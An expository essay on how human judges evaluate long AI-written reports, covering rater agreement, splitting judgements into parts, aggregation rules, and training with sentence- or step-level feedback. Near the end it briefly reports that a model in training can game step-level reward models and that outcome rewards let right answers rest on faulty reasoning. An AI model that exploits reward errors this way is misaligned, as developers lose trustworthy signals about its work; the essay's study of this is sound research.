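This account fits the clinical results, but agreement figures alone are weak support for it. A translation experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which texts were coherent. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators gave 18,420 scores to English-to-Korean translations, marking errors before scoring. They scored one segment at a time, usually a sentence or paragraph. Some segments appeared alone, some in a complete document translated by one system, and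 the rest in documents the researchers had assembled from several systems' translations, so a name, for instance, could be translated differently from one segment to the next.

The stitched documents scored highest, averaging 86.9, when they should have scored lower. Coherent documents averaged 86.1 and segments alone 85.6. The scoring form had no place to record incoherence, though people could detect it when asked. When three raters compared matched passages and picked the one that read as the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

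Translation researchers began scoring segments within a document after early attempts to score whole documents produced low agreement between raters. The scores became more consistent, but this evidence suggests they missed the quality that judging whole documents was meant to reveal. A developer who chooses the unit with the highest agreement could make the same mistake.

The same judgements can even give opposite results when agreement is calculated over different units. In Kim and colleagues' study, judges agreed most on the coherent documents when agreement was calculated per document, but least on those same documents when it was calculated per segment. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports something similar for labels describing how news articles frame time. Annotators labelled sentences, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only whether a label appeared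 anywhere in the article, regardless of which sentences it was applied to.

A small unit doesn't guarantee a simple question. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a single sentence could contain several explicit and implicit evaluations, and that annotators disagreed when they attended to different ones. Krishna and colleagues used clauses for a similar reason. But *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that people differ in how they divide a summary into its smallest facts, which makes the results harder to reproduce. The output should therefore be divided once, before judging, so that every judge sees the same pieces.

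Agreement between annotators can depend on the criterion even when the unit stays the same. In *MAPLE* (2026), annotators marked the sentences in medical papers that dealt with particular topics. Agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.93 for funding and trial registration, which papers usually state almost word for word in one place. It was 0.44 for a trial's comparison treatment, because trials of combined treatments don't always separate the groups clearly.

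Asking about the whole doesn't make a vague question reliable either. In a small study in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), people agreed 78% of the time about content, 64% about style and only 40% about how useful a text would be as a draft to edit. In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowdworkers compared whole summaries, many of them about 200 words long, on a five-point scale. Between 46% and 50% of their judgements matched the majority, while random clicking would have matched it 45.7% of the time. Some qualities exist only in the whole, which is the reason to ask about it even if the answers turn out to be noisy.

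### What essay markers found

Examiners have a similar choice. In holistic scoring, a marker gives an essay one overall mark. In analytic scoring, the marker gives separate marks for qualities such as argument and use of evidence, and usually adds them up. Analytic scoring splits the judgment into parts, but the marker still has to read the whole essay.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examined human marks for students' written answers to tasks in economics and medicine. Markers disagreed on most of the economics criteria. They often agreed more on the overall score, though agreement stayed below 0.80. The study concludes that the overall score is better suited to placing students at a level. With clauses, smaller questions brought more agreement, but every judge can see where a clause begins and ends. Two markers may have different ideas of where "argument" ends and "use of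 evidence" begins. If one gives 4 and 2 for these and the other gives 2 and 4, they disagree on both criteria but agree on the total.

Raters can therefore agree on a total score while disagreeing about what is wrong with the work. This disagreement matters to a developer who wants to know what to fix, though it may not matter if only a grade is needed.

Separate criteria also don't guarantee independent judgements, because a judge's bad first impression can affect every answer, as seems to have happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. If the answers on ten criteria all reflect the same first impression, they give the developer no more information than one answer would. Giving each criterion to a different judge would prevent this, but every judge would have to read the whole report. For the agent's report, five judges would need nearly seven hours of reading in total, compared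 with 83 minutes for one.

Someone also has to write the criteria. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders each wrote their own list of criteria for the same questions. The lists averaged 10.7 items and differed by 3.6 items between graders, and fewer than half of the pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. On one answer, scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared list would have removed much of that variation, but every grader would then have missed whatever its author forgot. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* notes a related problem with judging raters by agreement. Adding a more accurate rater to a less accurate group would lower the group's agreement.

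### Ratings, rankings and finer scales

After choosing what to ask about, the developer has to choose whether judges rate one output at a time or compare two. The two methods often give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for short chatbot answers and, separately, comparisons of the same answers. In 58% of 500 pairs, the ratings and the comparison differed on which answer was better or whether the two were equal.

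Some of this inconsistency is ordinary noise. Even when everyone answered the same comparison question, a fourth judge matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when one side said "equal". The answers in the inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality. But Bansal and colleagues found that people sometimes focused on different qualities in the two formats, giving higher ratings to denser answers but preferring the more accurate answer in a direct comparison.

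The choice between ratings and comparisons can also affect how much improvement a later test shows. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to select a chatbot's best answers. When people compared answers, selection by the comparison-trained model produced a gain of 11.2 percentage points over the original chatbot, and selection by the rating-trained model produced 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the rating-trained model. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement.

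For long reports, ratings have a practical advantage because the judge reads only one report instead of two. Best–worst scaling, in which judges pick the best and worst of several items, needs even more reading, though *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarising dialogue, notes that it is more reliable. With four reports, picking the best and worst settles five of the six possible comparisons, but reading all four takes five and a half hours.

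More answer options usually lower raw agreement, even if judges are no worse at the task. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues had people answer questions about how 284 papers used human evaluation. These contributors matched the lead researchers, in a test on five papers, on 81% of yes-or-no questions, 69% of multiple-choice questions with one answer and 53% of those allowing several. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, hardly changed, at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.46. Only about half of the papers they reviewed gave any guidelines for judges, so readers often can't tell what a published agreement figure refers to.

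Bologna and colleagues reduced their five-point ratings to three points because the finer distinctions added variation but nothing useful. Finer scales did help the trained prediction method that Kagrecha and colleagues tested, because a trained model can learn how each person tends to rate, which simple averaging ignores. For example, a 6 means more from someone who usually gives 3 than from someone who usually gives 8.

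That model needs training data, so it saves work only when there are many tasks. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, averaging uses 20 people on each of 10,000 tasks, or 200,000 answers. The trained method needs only 14 people per task, plus 20 extra people on each of 1,000 tasks for training, for a total of 160,000 answers. It saves six answers per task but uses 20,000 for training, so it breaks even at about 3,300 tasks. If the tasks were long reports that took half an hour per answer, reaching that point would take about 33,000 hours. Finer scales with trained aggregation make sense for large collections of quick judgements, while a small project with long reports will usually do better with a few clearly defined options.

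### Judging only some of the parts

If checking every part costs too much, judges can check a random sample. Bologna and colleagues estimated the effect by recalculating their physicians' ratings from three sentences per answer instead of six. The three-sentence ratings correlated above 0.8 with the six-sentence ratings, at about half the cost. For correctness, they also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did.

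The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the three sentences are also half of the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.71. The physicians could also see the full answer, so their workload fell because they judged fewer sentences, not because they saw less text. With a 20,000-word report, reading is a large part of the work.

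Krishna and colleagues got a stronger result by having each judge check a random half of the clauses in each summary. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the resulting ranking of summaries with the ranking from all the clauses. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, although the judges' scores varied 30–40% more than with all the clauses. Each of the three judges had a different half, so together they covered about 88% of the clauses. Anyone copying this method should also give each judge a different sample, because otherwise half the clauses would go unchecked.

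Sampling works well for estimating how common faults are, but poorly for finding a rare one. Suppose 12 of the 40 sections in the agent's report contain a serious error, and a judge reads 14 at random and recognises every error in them. The judge is almost certain to find at least one faulty section, and the estimated share of faulty sections will typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true 30%. If only one section is faulty, the judge has a 35% chance of reading it, and a 17.5% chance of finding the error if they notice only half of the errors they read. To have a 95% chance of reading the faulty section, the judge would need to read 38 sections.

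Krishna and colleagues make the same reservation about summaries with very few errors, but the systems they studied made so many errors that this hardly mattered. As AI systems improve, serious errors become rarer and a sample with no serious errors becomes less reassuring. If three of the 40 sections were faulty, a random sample of 14 would still miss all three 26% of the time. Sampling is therefore reasonable for comparing two systems over many reports, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular report is safe to use.

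### Matching the unit to the question

The time estimates below are for the 20,000-word report and use the same reading speed and checking rates as before. They are rough minimums, and the reading times don't include checking sources.

| What the developer wants to know | Unit to ask about | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the individual claims true? | Clause or sentence, with sources to hand | 24–40 hours | Judges miss omissions and contradictions between distant claims |
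| Where are the faults? | Passages the judge marks, plus an overall score | Reading time plus about 9% | The developer treats unmarked passages as sound |
| Is each step of the argument sound? | Section | 2 minutes' reading per section | The judge accepts an assumption that another section contradicts |
| How common are faulty sections? | Random sample of sections | 30 minutes for 14 sections | A rare but serious fault falls outside the sample |
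| Does the report answer the question? | Whole report | 83 minutes | Length or polish stands in for relevance |
| Do the parts fit together? | Whole report, with a direct question about consistency | 83 minutes, plus time to look back | The judge forgets earlier sections, or the form has no place for the answer |
| Is anything important missing? | Whole report against a prepared checklist | 83 minutes, plus writing the checklist | The checklist has the same gap as the report |
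| Which of two reports is more useful? | Both whole reports | 167 minutes | Judges mean different things by "useful", or pick by surface features |

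## Combining judgements of parts into a judgement of the whole

Suppose the developer has a verdict on each of the 40 sections and needs one verdict on the report. Good section verdicts don't guarantee a good overall verdict, because small mistakes can add up across sections and some faults are visible only when sections are compared. The rule for combining the verdicts can also hide an important one.

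### When splitting a hard question helps

Psychologists use the term "judgemental decomposition" for splitting a question into parts, answering each part and calculating the overall answer from the results. For example, someone who has no idea how many copies a magazine on exotic animals would sell could estimate how many households keep such animals and what share of them would subscribe.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) tested whether splitting a question into parts improves people's estimates, using questions such as the value of cars imported into the United States. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the results in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). On six problems with very large answers and widely varying guesses, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99.3 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3.0. On five problems with smaller answers and closer guesses, decomposition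 raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This contrast may be exaggerated, because direct guesses are likely to do badly on problems where people's guesses vary widely.

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a new experiment in which 280 people estimated quantities either directly or in parts. Splitting improved estimates of five of the six large quantities. For the yearly number of car accidents, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting worsened estimates of three of the four smaller quantities. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. People's estimates of the parts varied as much as their direct estimates of the answer, and the median estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of two.

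According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting an estimate into parts works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all too high or all too low. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, an earlier paper by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, also found in an experiment with 151 people that splitting helped most when people knew little about the problem.

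A 20,000-word report is hard to judge as a whole, but whether its parts are easier to judge depends on the criterion, as it did for the physicians who rated clinical answers. More fundamentally, the experimenters supplied formulas that gave the right answer if the parts were right, whereas nobody has a formula for calculating the quality of a report from the quality of its 40 sections.

In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build their own formulas for checking an estimate they had been given, which is closer to a judge's job. The formulas were complete and useful, but a false belief about one fact in a formula could seriously bias the result.

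### Errors that cancel and errors that every part shares

Splitting can also reduce random error, the variation in a person's answers to the same question. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in a probability calculated from parts and compared it with the error in a direct estimate.

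A simple example shows when splitting helps. Suppose a report's conclusion relies on a dataset that may be flawed. The judge can estimate the probability that the conclusion is right directly, or calculate it:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{flawed})$$

Suppose each probability the judge states has an independent random error of 10 percentage points, and the dataset has a 50% chance of being sound. If the conclusion has a 60% chance of being right with sound data and a 40% chance with flawed data, the calculated answer has a random error of about 7 points, compared with 10 for a direct estimate. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the error is about 11 points, slightly worse than a direct estimate. In the second case, the conclusion depends so heavily on the dataset that an error in judging the dataset causes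 a nearly equal error in the final answer.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments with this kind of split. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and the researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency. The calculated probabilities were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, studied how random error builds up when people add scores for separate attributes. For an average of $n$ equally noisy scores, the standard error is

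$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the error in one score and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in any two. If each section score is off by about 2 points out of 10 and the errors are independent, the average of 40 scores is off by only 0.32. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is off by 1.43, and adding more sections could never bring it below 1.41. Errors become correlated when, for example, one judge scores every section under the influence of the same first impression.

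Correlated errors do more damage when the parts are multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives the same warning.

Shared errors also affect the chance of catching a fault. Suppose ten sections contain unrelated errors, and a judge has a 50% chance of recognising each one. The chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand. Now suppose all ten sections use the same wrong growth rate, and there is a 50% chance that the judge doesn't know it is wrong. A judge who doesn't know will accept it in every section, so the chance of missing it all ten times is also 50%. The developer would learn no more about the growth rate from ten favourable section verdicts than from one.

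### Why probabilities for the parts can add up to too much

A judge could state the probability of a serious error in each section instead of marking it sound or faulty. But probabilities for separate possibilities often add up to more than they should. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that this happens because people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out the possibilities within an event, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally makes the event seem more likely.

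*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. Fifty-two physicians read about a man admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. On average, they gave 14% to dying in hospital, 26% to leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% to living between one and ten years, and 69% to living more than ten years. One of these must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they totalled 164%. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages totalled 99%.

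The pull towards 50:50 described earlier would produce a similar pattern. With two outcomes, it raises one answer as much as it lowers the other, while with four it mostly raises the answers. But no single strength of pull fits the physicians' numbers. Their total of 164% requires a weight of 64% on 50:50, while an answer of 14% is possible only if that weight is at most 28%.

In another test, 59 hospital doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Some gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the rest saw a list with three more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the longer list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but got 69% in total. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the longer one, close to the 33% and 17% it would get if doctors divided probability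 equally among the options.

Wording changed decisions as well. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and headache. 20% recommended a head scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also named four other causes, including a brain infection. A form that lists possible faults may likewise remind judges to look for them and make each one seem more likely.

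Later experiments show that the effect can disappear or reverse. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when the named examples were typical of the category, and lower probabilities when they were atypical. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, apparently because it made the description harder to process. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which the probabilities of the parts add up to less than 100%. So developers can't fix the problem by scaling every total down by the same factor.

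When there are many parts, small overestimates for each one can produce a large overestimate for the whole. If each of 40 sections independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one in the report is 33%. If the judge says 5% for each section, the calculated chance is 87%. Asking how many of the 40 sections are likely to contain a serious error may be safer, because Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies.

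### Forty chances of a false alarm

Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a sound section 2% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, a sound report with 40 sections has a 45% chance (0.98^40) of getting no flags. A rule that rejects any report with a flagged section would therefore reject 55% of sound reports. To reduce that to 5%, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about one sound section in 800.

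A rate of 2% is already optimistic, since none of the false-alarm rates in the earlier experiments was below 18%.

Suppose one report in five has a serious error in one section, and the judge recognises it 60% of the time. The judge will flag 82% of the faulty reports, some of them for the wrong reason, and 55% of the sound ones. Only 27% of flagged reports will be faulty, so a developer who trains on these verdicts will mostly penalise sound reports.

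Having a second person check each flag helps, and it takes little work because a sound report gets fewer than one false flag on average. If the second person rejects 80% of false flags and keeps 90% of real ones, the share of sound reports that are still flagged falls to 15%, and about half of the reports still flagged are faulty. The check works less well if both people share a misconception, such as believing that an unusual but valid statistical method is wrong.

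### Average, weighted sum or worst section

The simplest rule is to average the section scores. A weighted sum gives some sections more influence, and a worst-part rule gives the report the score of its weakest section. The table applies these rules to four imaginary reports. Section 23 contains the central calculation, so it counts five times in the weighted score. I divided the weighted sum by the total weight to keep it on a ten-point scale.

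| Report | Average | Weighted | Worst section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every section scores 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Section 23 has a fatal error and scores 1; the rest score 9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Half the sections, including 23, score 1; the rest score 9 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Every section scores 9, but section 6 contradicts section 31 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9 |

Averaging hides a rare, serious fault. The report with a wrong central calculation gets a higher average score than the one that is decent throughout, even when section 23, which contains the calculation, counts five times. A larger weight would reverse the order, but the developer would have to know in advance which section to give it to. Fixed weights also can't represent dependence between sections. If section 30 only matters when section 23 is right, section 30's weight should fall to zero once someone finds the error in section 23.

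The worst-part rule catches the fatal error, but it ignores how widespread the problems are, so it gives the second and third reports the same score. It also penalises longer reports. Suppose every section deserves an 8, and scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will average about 6.5 in a ten-section report and 5.8 in a 40-section report, although the two are equally good. The rule is best reserved for a few faults that would make the report unusable, with a second person confirming them.

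All three rules give the highest score to the report that contradicts itself, because the contradiction isn't in any of the section scores.

### Contradictions between sections

A contradiction could lie between any two of the 40 sections, which makes 40 × 39 / 2, or 780, pairs to check. At a minute per pair, this takes 13 hours, assuming the judge already has the content in mind or in notes. Rereading both sections each time would take about 54 hours. Doubling the report's length would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, to 3,160.

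Sampling doesn't solve this, since 14 random sections include both halves of a given contradiction only 12% of the time. Dividing the report among four people, with ten sections each, leaves just 180 of the 780 pairs with a single reader. The other 77% are pairs that nobody has read in full. (For some kinds of output, it is possible to prove that comparisons within parts can't settle which whole is better.)

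Some contradictions involve more than two sections. Revenue in section 6 and costs in section 20 may each be plausible, and only someone who subtracts one from the other will notice that the profit in section 31 is wrong. With 40 sections, there are 9,880 groups of three, which is too many to check.

Comparing notes on the sections is much faster than comparing the sections themselves. While reading, the judge can record the main figures, definitions, data sources and assumptions each section uses, then sort the notes by subject. If eight sections use a growth rate, the eight values appear in one column, where a value that differs from the rest is easy to see. At a minute per section, this adds 40 minutes to the 83 minutes of reading. The method will miss assumptions that a section relies on without stating, and the judge has to recognise that "annual expansion" in one section and "growth"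 in another mean the same thing.

### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

A judge can also use the section scores to inform an overall verdict, instead of calculating the verdict from them. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend this for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), where they call it the "mediating assessments protocol". A board considering an acquisition would first choose a handful of important attributes, such as the quality of the other company's managers. It would rate each attribute on its own evidence, and discuss the acquisition as a whole only once it could see all the ratings. It would start with any attributes that could decide the matter alone, so that a clear failure could end the process early.

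The main evidence comes from the Israeli Army, where Kahneman introduced a structured interview in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits an overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. He had them score six attributes, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of those scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

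This is a good reason to put the overall verdict last, and the earlier study of translators who marked errors before scoring also supports doing so. There is less evidence for the full business protocol. Members of a venture capital firm said that it saved time and led to several better investments, but according to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, the protocol's quantitative effects will take years to assess.

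The protocol advises against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because they leave no room for interactions between attributes. The second reason also applies to reports, but executives' rejection of weights isn't evidence that weighted scores are less accurate.

Giving each section to a different person would stop one first impression from affecting every score, but nobody could then spot contradictions. I would therefore rate about six qualities of the whole report, including consistency between sections, so that a contradiction lowers at least one rating.

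A judge who gives a final verdict can consider how the sections depend on each other, but the verdict may not show the judge's reasons. A judge may see a low rating for the central calculation and still approve the report because it reads well. The developer should keep the separate ratings and ask the judge to explain any verdict that departs from them.

### Which questions to ask, and in what order

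The order below puts the questions that could end the review first and the overall verdict last. Nobody has tested this exact sequence on AI-written reports. Working through it would take roughly three hours for the 20,000-word report, plus time to check sources. A judge with 30 minutes should stop after the second question and record that the rest is unchecked.

1. **What does the main conclusion depend on?** Before reading the report, the judge lists what it ought to cover. They then read the summary and conclusion and write down the few claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false.
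2. **Are those claims true?** The judge checks them against sources or repeats the calculation. If one is clearly false, a second person confirms it and the review can end.
3. **Is each section sound, and what does it rely on?** The judge scores each section and notes its main figures, definitions, data sources and assumptions.
4. **Which sections rely on the same thing?** The judge checks each shared dataset or assumption directly, and counts the sections that depend on it as one piece of evidence.
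5. **Do any sections disagree?** The judge sorts the notes by subject, looks for conflicting values, and checks that figures which should add up across sections do.
6. **If every section were right, would the conclusion follow?** Forty accurate sections can still fail to support the recommendation at the end.
7. **What is missing?** The judge compares the report with the list made before reading it.
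8. **Is the report good enough for its purpose?** A second person first checks any remaining fault that could sink the report. The judge then looks at all the scores together and gives an overall verdict, with a reason if it differs from what the scores suggest.

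## Training a model on judgements of parts

Verdicts on the parts of a report can support a decision about that report, and a developer can also use them to train the model that wrote it. They are attractive for training because a single score for a long output doesn't show which parts raised or lowered it.

### One score for five sentences

Suppose a model explains in five sentences why food cooks slowly in the mountains. The fourth sentence says that water takes longer to start boiling there, which is false because water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains and reaches it sooner. The developer can give the whole answer −1 for containing an error, or give each sentence +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false.

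| Sentence | One score for the answer | One score per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure falls with altitude. | −1 | +1 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. | −1 | +1 |
| At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90°C. | −1 | +1 |
| Water therefore takes longer to come to the boil. | −1 | −1 |
| Food cooks slowly because the boiling water is cooler. | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a model writes five sentences, one of which is false. If the whole output gets a single low score, training makes all five sentences less likely, including the four true ones. If each sentence is scored separately, training mainly makes the false one less likely. Working out which part of an output was responsible for its score is called the credit assignment problem.

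Training on whole-answer scores can solve this problem by comparing many answers, but it needs more of them as answers get longer. Suppose the score is the number of true sentences, and each sentence is independently true 80% of the time. Whether the fourth sentence is true changes the score by 1, while the other four sentences give the score a standard deviation of 0.8. Comparing five answers where the fourth sentence is true with five where it is false measures its effect with a standard error of about 0.5. In a report of a thousand sentences, the other sentences give the score a standard deviation of about 12.6, so the same precision takes about 1,280 reports of each kind.

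Sentence scores help only if they are accurate enough. The crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences mislabelled about a quarter of them. If such mistakes were random, a true sentence would still get +0.5 on average and a false one −0.5, so training would favour true sentences. But if judges consistently accepted false sentences that sounded confident, sentence-level training would teach the model to write them.

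### Separate rewards for separate faults

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of this idea in RLHF. A small language model used supplied passages to answer questions in roughly 100 words or less. Workers marked the errors in one answer to each of about 2,800 questions. The researchers then trained three reward models. The first checked each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, the second checked each sentence for factual errors, and the third checked the whole answer for missing information.

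During reinforcement learning, each reward model gives its score at the end of the piece it has judged. The reward for token $t$ (a word or part of a word) is

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k R_k(t) - \beta \log\frac{P(t)}{P_0(t)}$$

where $R_k(t)$ is reward model $k$'s score for a piece that ends at that token, and zero if no piece ends there. $w_k$ is the model's weight. The last term penalises the language model for giving the token a much higher probability ($P$) than it did before reinforcement learning ($P_0$). With the weights in the study, a relevant but false sentence without commas earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and a relevant and true one earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

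For comparison, the same workers judged which answers were better overall, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on their choices. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. But workers had four answers to read per question when comparing, and only one to mark and correct in the other task, so the equal cost doesn't mean that marking an answer is as quick as comparing it.

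Answers from the model trained on marked errors had fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. On 200 test questions, people found them more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. The gap was smaller for overall quality, where people rated them better on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. That difference could easily be chance.

The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline. It predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous, but 2,800 questions may also have been too few to learn from overall choices. The study is evidence that training on marked errors can work better than training on comparisons when labels are scarce, but its model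 was tiny and its answers were very short by current standards.

### Rewriting the passages people disliked

Annotators' marks can also be used to produce better training examples. After annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in each answer, CH-Wang and colleagues asked the model that had written the answer to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages therefore has six versions, including the original. Each pair of consecutive versions is a training example in which the later version should be better. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

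The researchers trained the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by making the better version more likely relative to the worse one. This partly avoids the credit assignment problem because the two versions are mostly identical, unlike two answers written independently, so training acts on the passage that changed.

Four people then compared answers from the resulting models. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the model trained on chains scored 1634 and one trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465. This implies that people would prefer the first model's answers about 73% of the time. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only 263 comparisons, spread across seven models and 40 prompts. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points.

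A model trained only on the first and last version of each answer had most of the benefit. It scored 1612, which implies that people would prefer the chain-trained model just 53% of the time. The developer may therefore need the marks to get a good rewrite, but may not need to train on the intermediate versions.

CH-Wang and colleagues warn that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so worse than the original. One standard training method sometimes failed catastrophically on the chains, so the researchers had to use another. The overall approach has been tested only on a model with 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether it would improve a frontier model.

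### Rewarding the steps or the answer

In mathematics, the natural part to judge is a step of reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. In the formal definition in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the learner sees the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision. The paper also separates the kind of feedback from the kind of reward model, because a model that scores steps can be trained without labelled steps.

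The first large comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), used school arithmetic. Annotators read a model's solution beside a correct one and marked the first step with a major mistake. This single mark labelled every step, since earlier steps counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

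They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. In some versions, a reward model helped choose the best of 96 attempts.

| How the model learned | Reward model used to choose | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
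| From final answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From written solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision did nearly as well on final answers and needed far fewer labels, since a final answer is a few tokens long and a written solution can be hundreds. It did worse on reasoning; one solution reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy, however. The 19.8% error rate is an average across two raters. It would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions in which both raters saw a mistake, and 31.7% if it counted those in which at least one did.

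Reward models trained only on final answers also judged individual steps quite well. Their predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used such a reward model for reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding right answers directly, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In a sales report, a misleading step might make readers like the conclusion more.

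Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision did better on final answers too. OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as in the earlier study. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of each step's probability of being correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each would score 0.60.

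The researchers used the reward model to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and 78.2% of its picks were right. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the process-supervised model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome-supervised model 63.8%. Choosing the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

Those two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied both kinds of labels for the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every dataset size, which they attribute to credit assignment. If a solution has 20 steps and each is right 80% of the time, only about 1% of solutions are right throughout. Learning that step 7 is the first mistake is therefore much more informative than learning that the solution is wrong, which was almost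 certain already. They attribute the small difference between the methods in the earlier study to its small number of step labels.

The 2023 result is about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the solution-writing model against their reward model, and step-level rewards have since caused problems when used for that kind of training. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that relying on them as the main reward is problematic, because a model in training can exploit systematic errors in the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that step-level rewards reintroduce an opaque reward model that can be gamed, which automatic checks of final answers had removed.

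People also provide fewer of the labels now. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers construct step labels automatically or get them from formal verification tools. It is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent was right, so they estimate the action's value from how the task turned out. This reduces the cost of labels but makes the process score depend on the outcome again.

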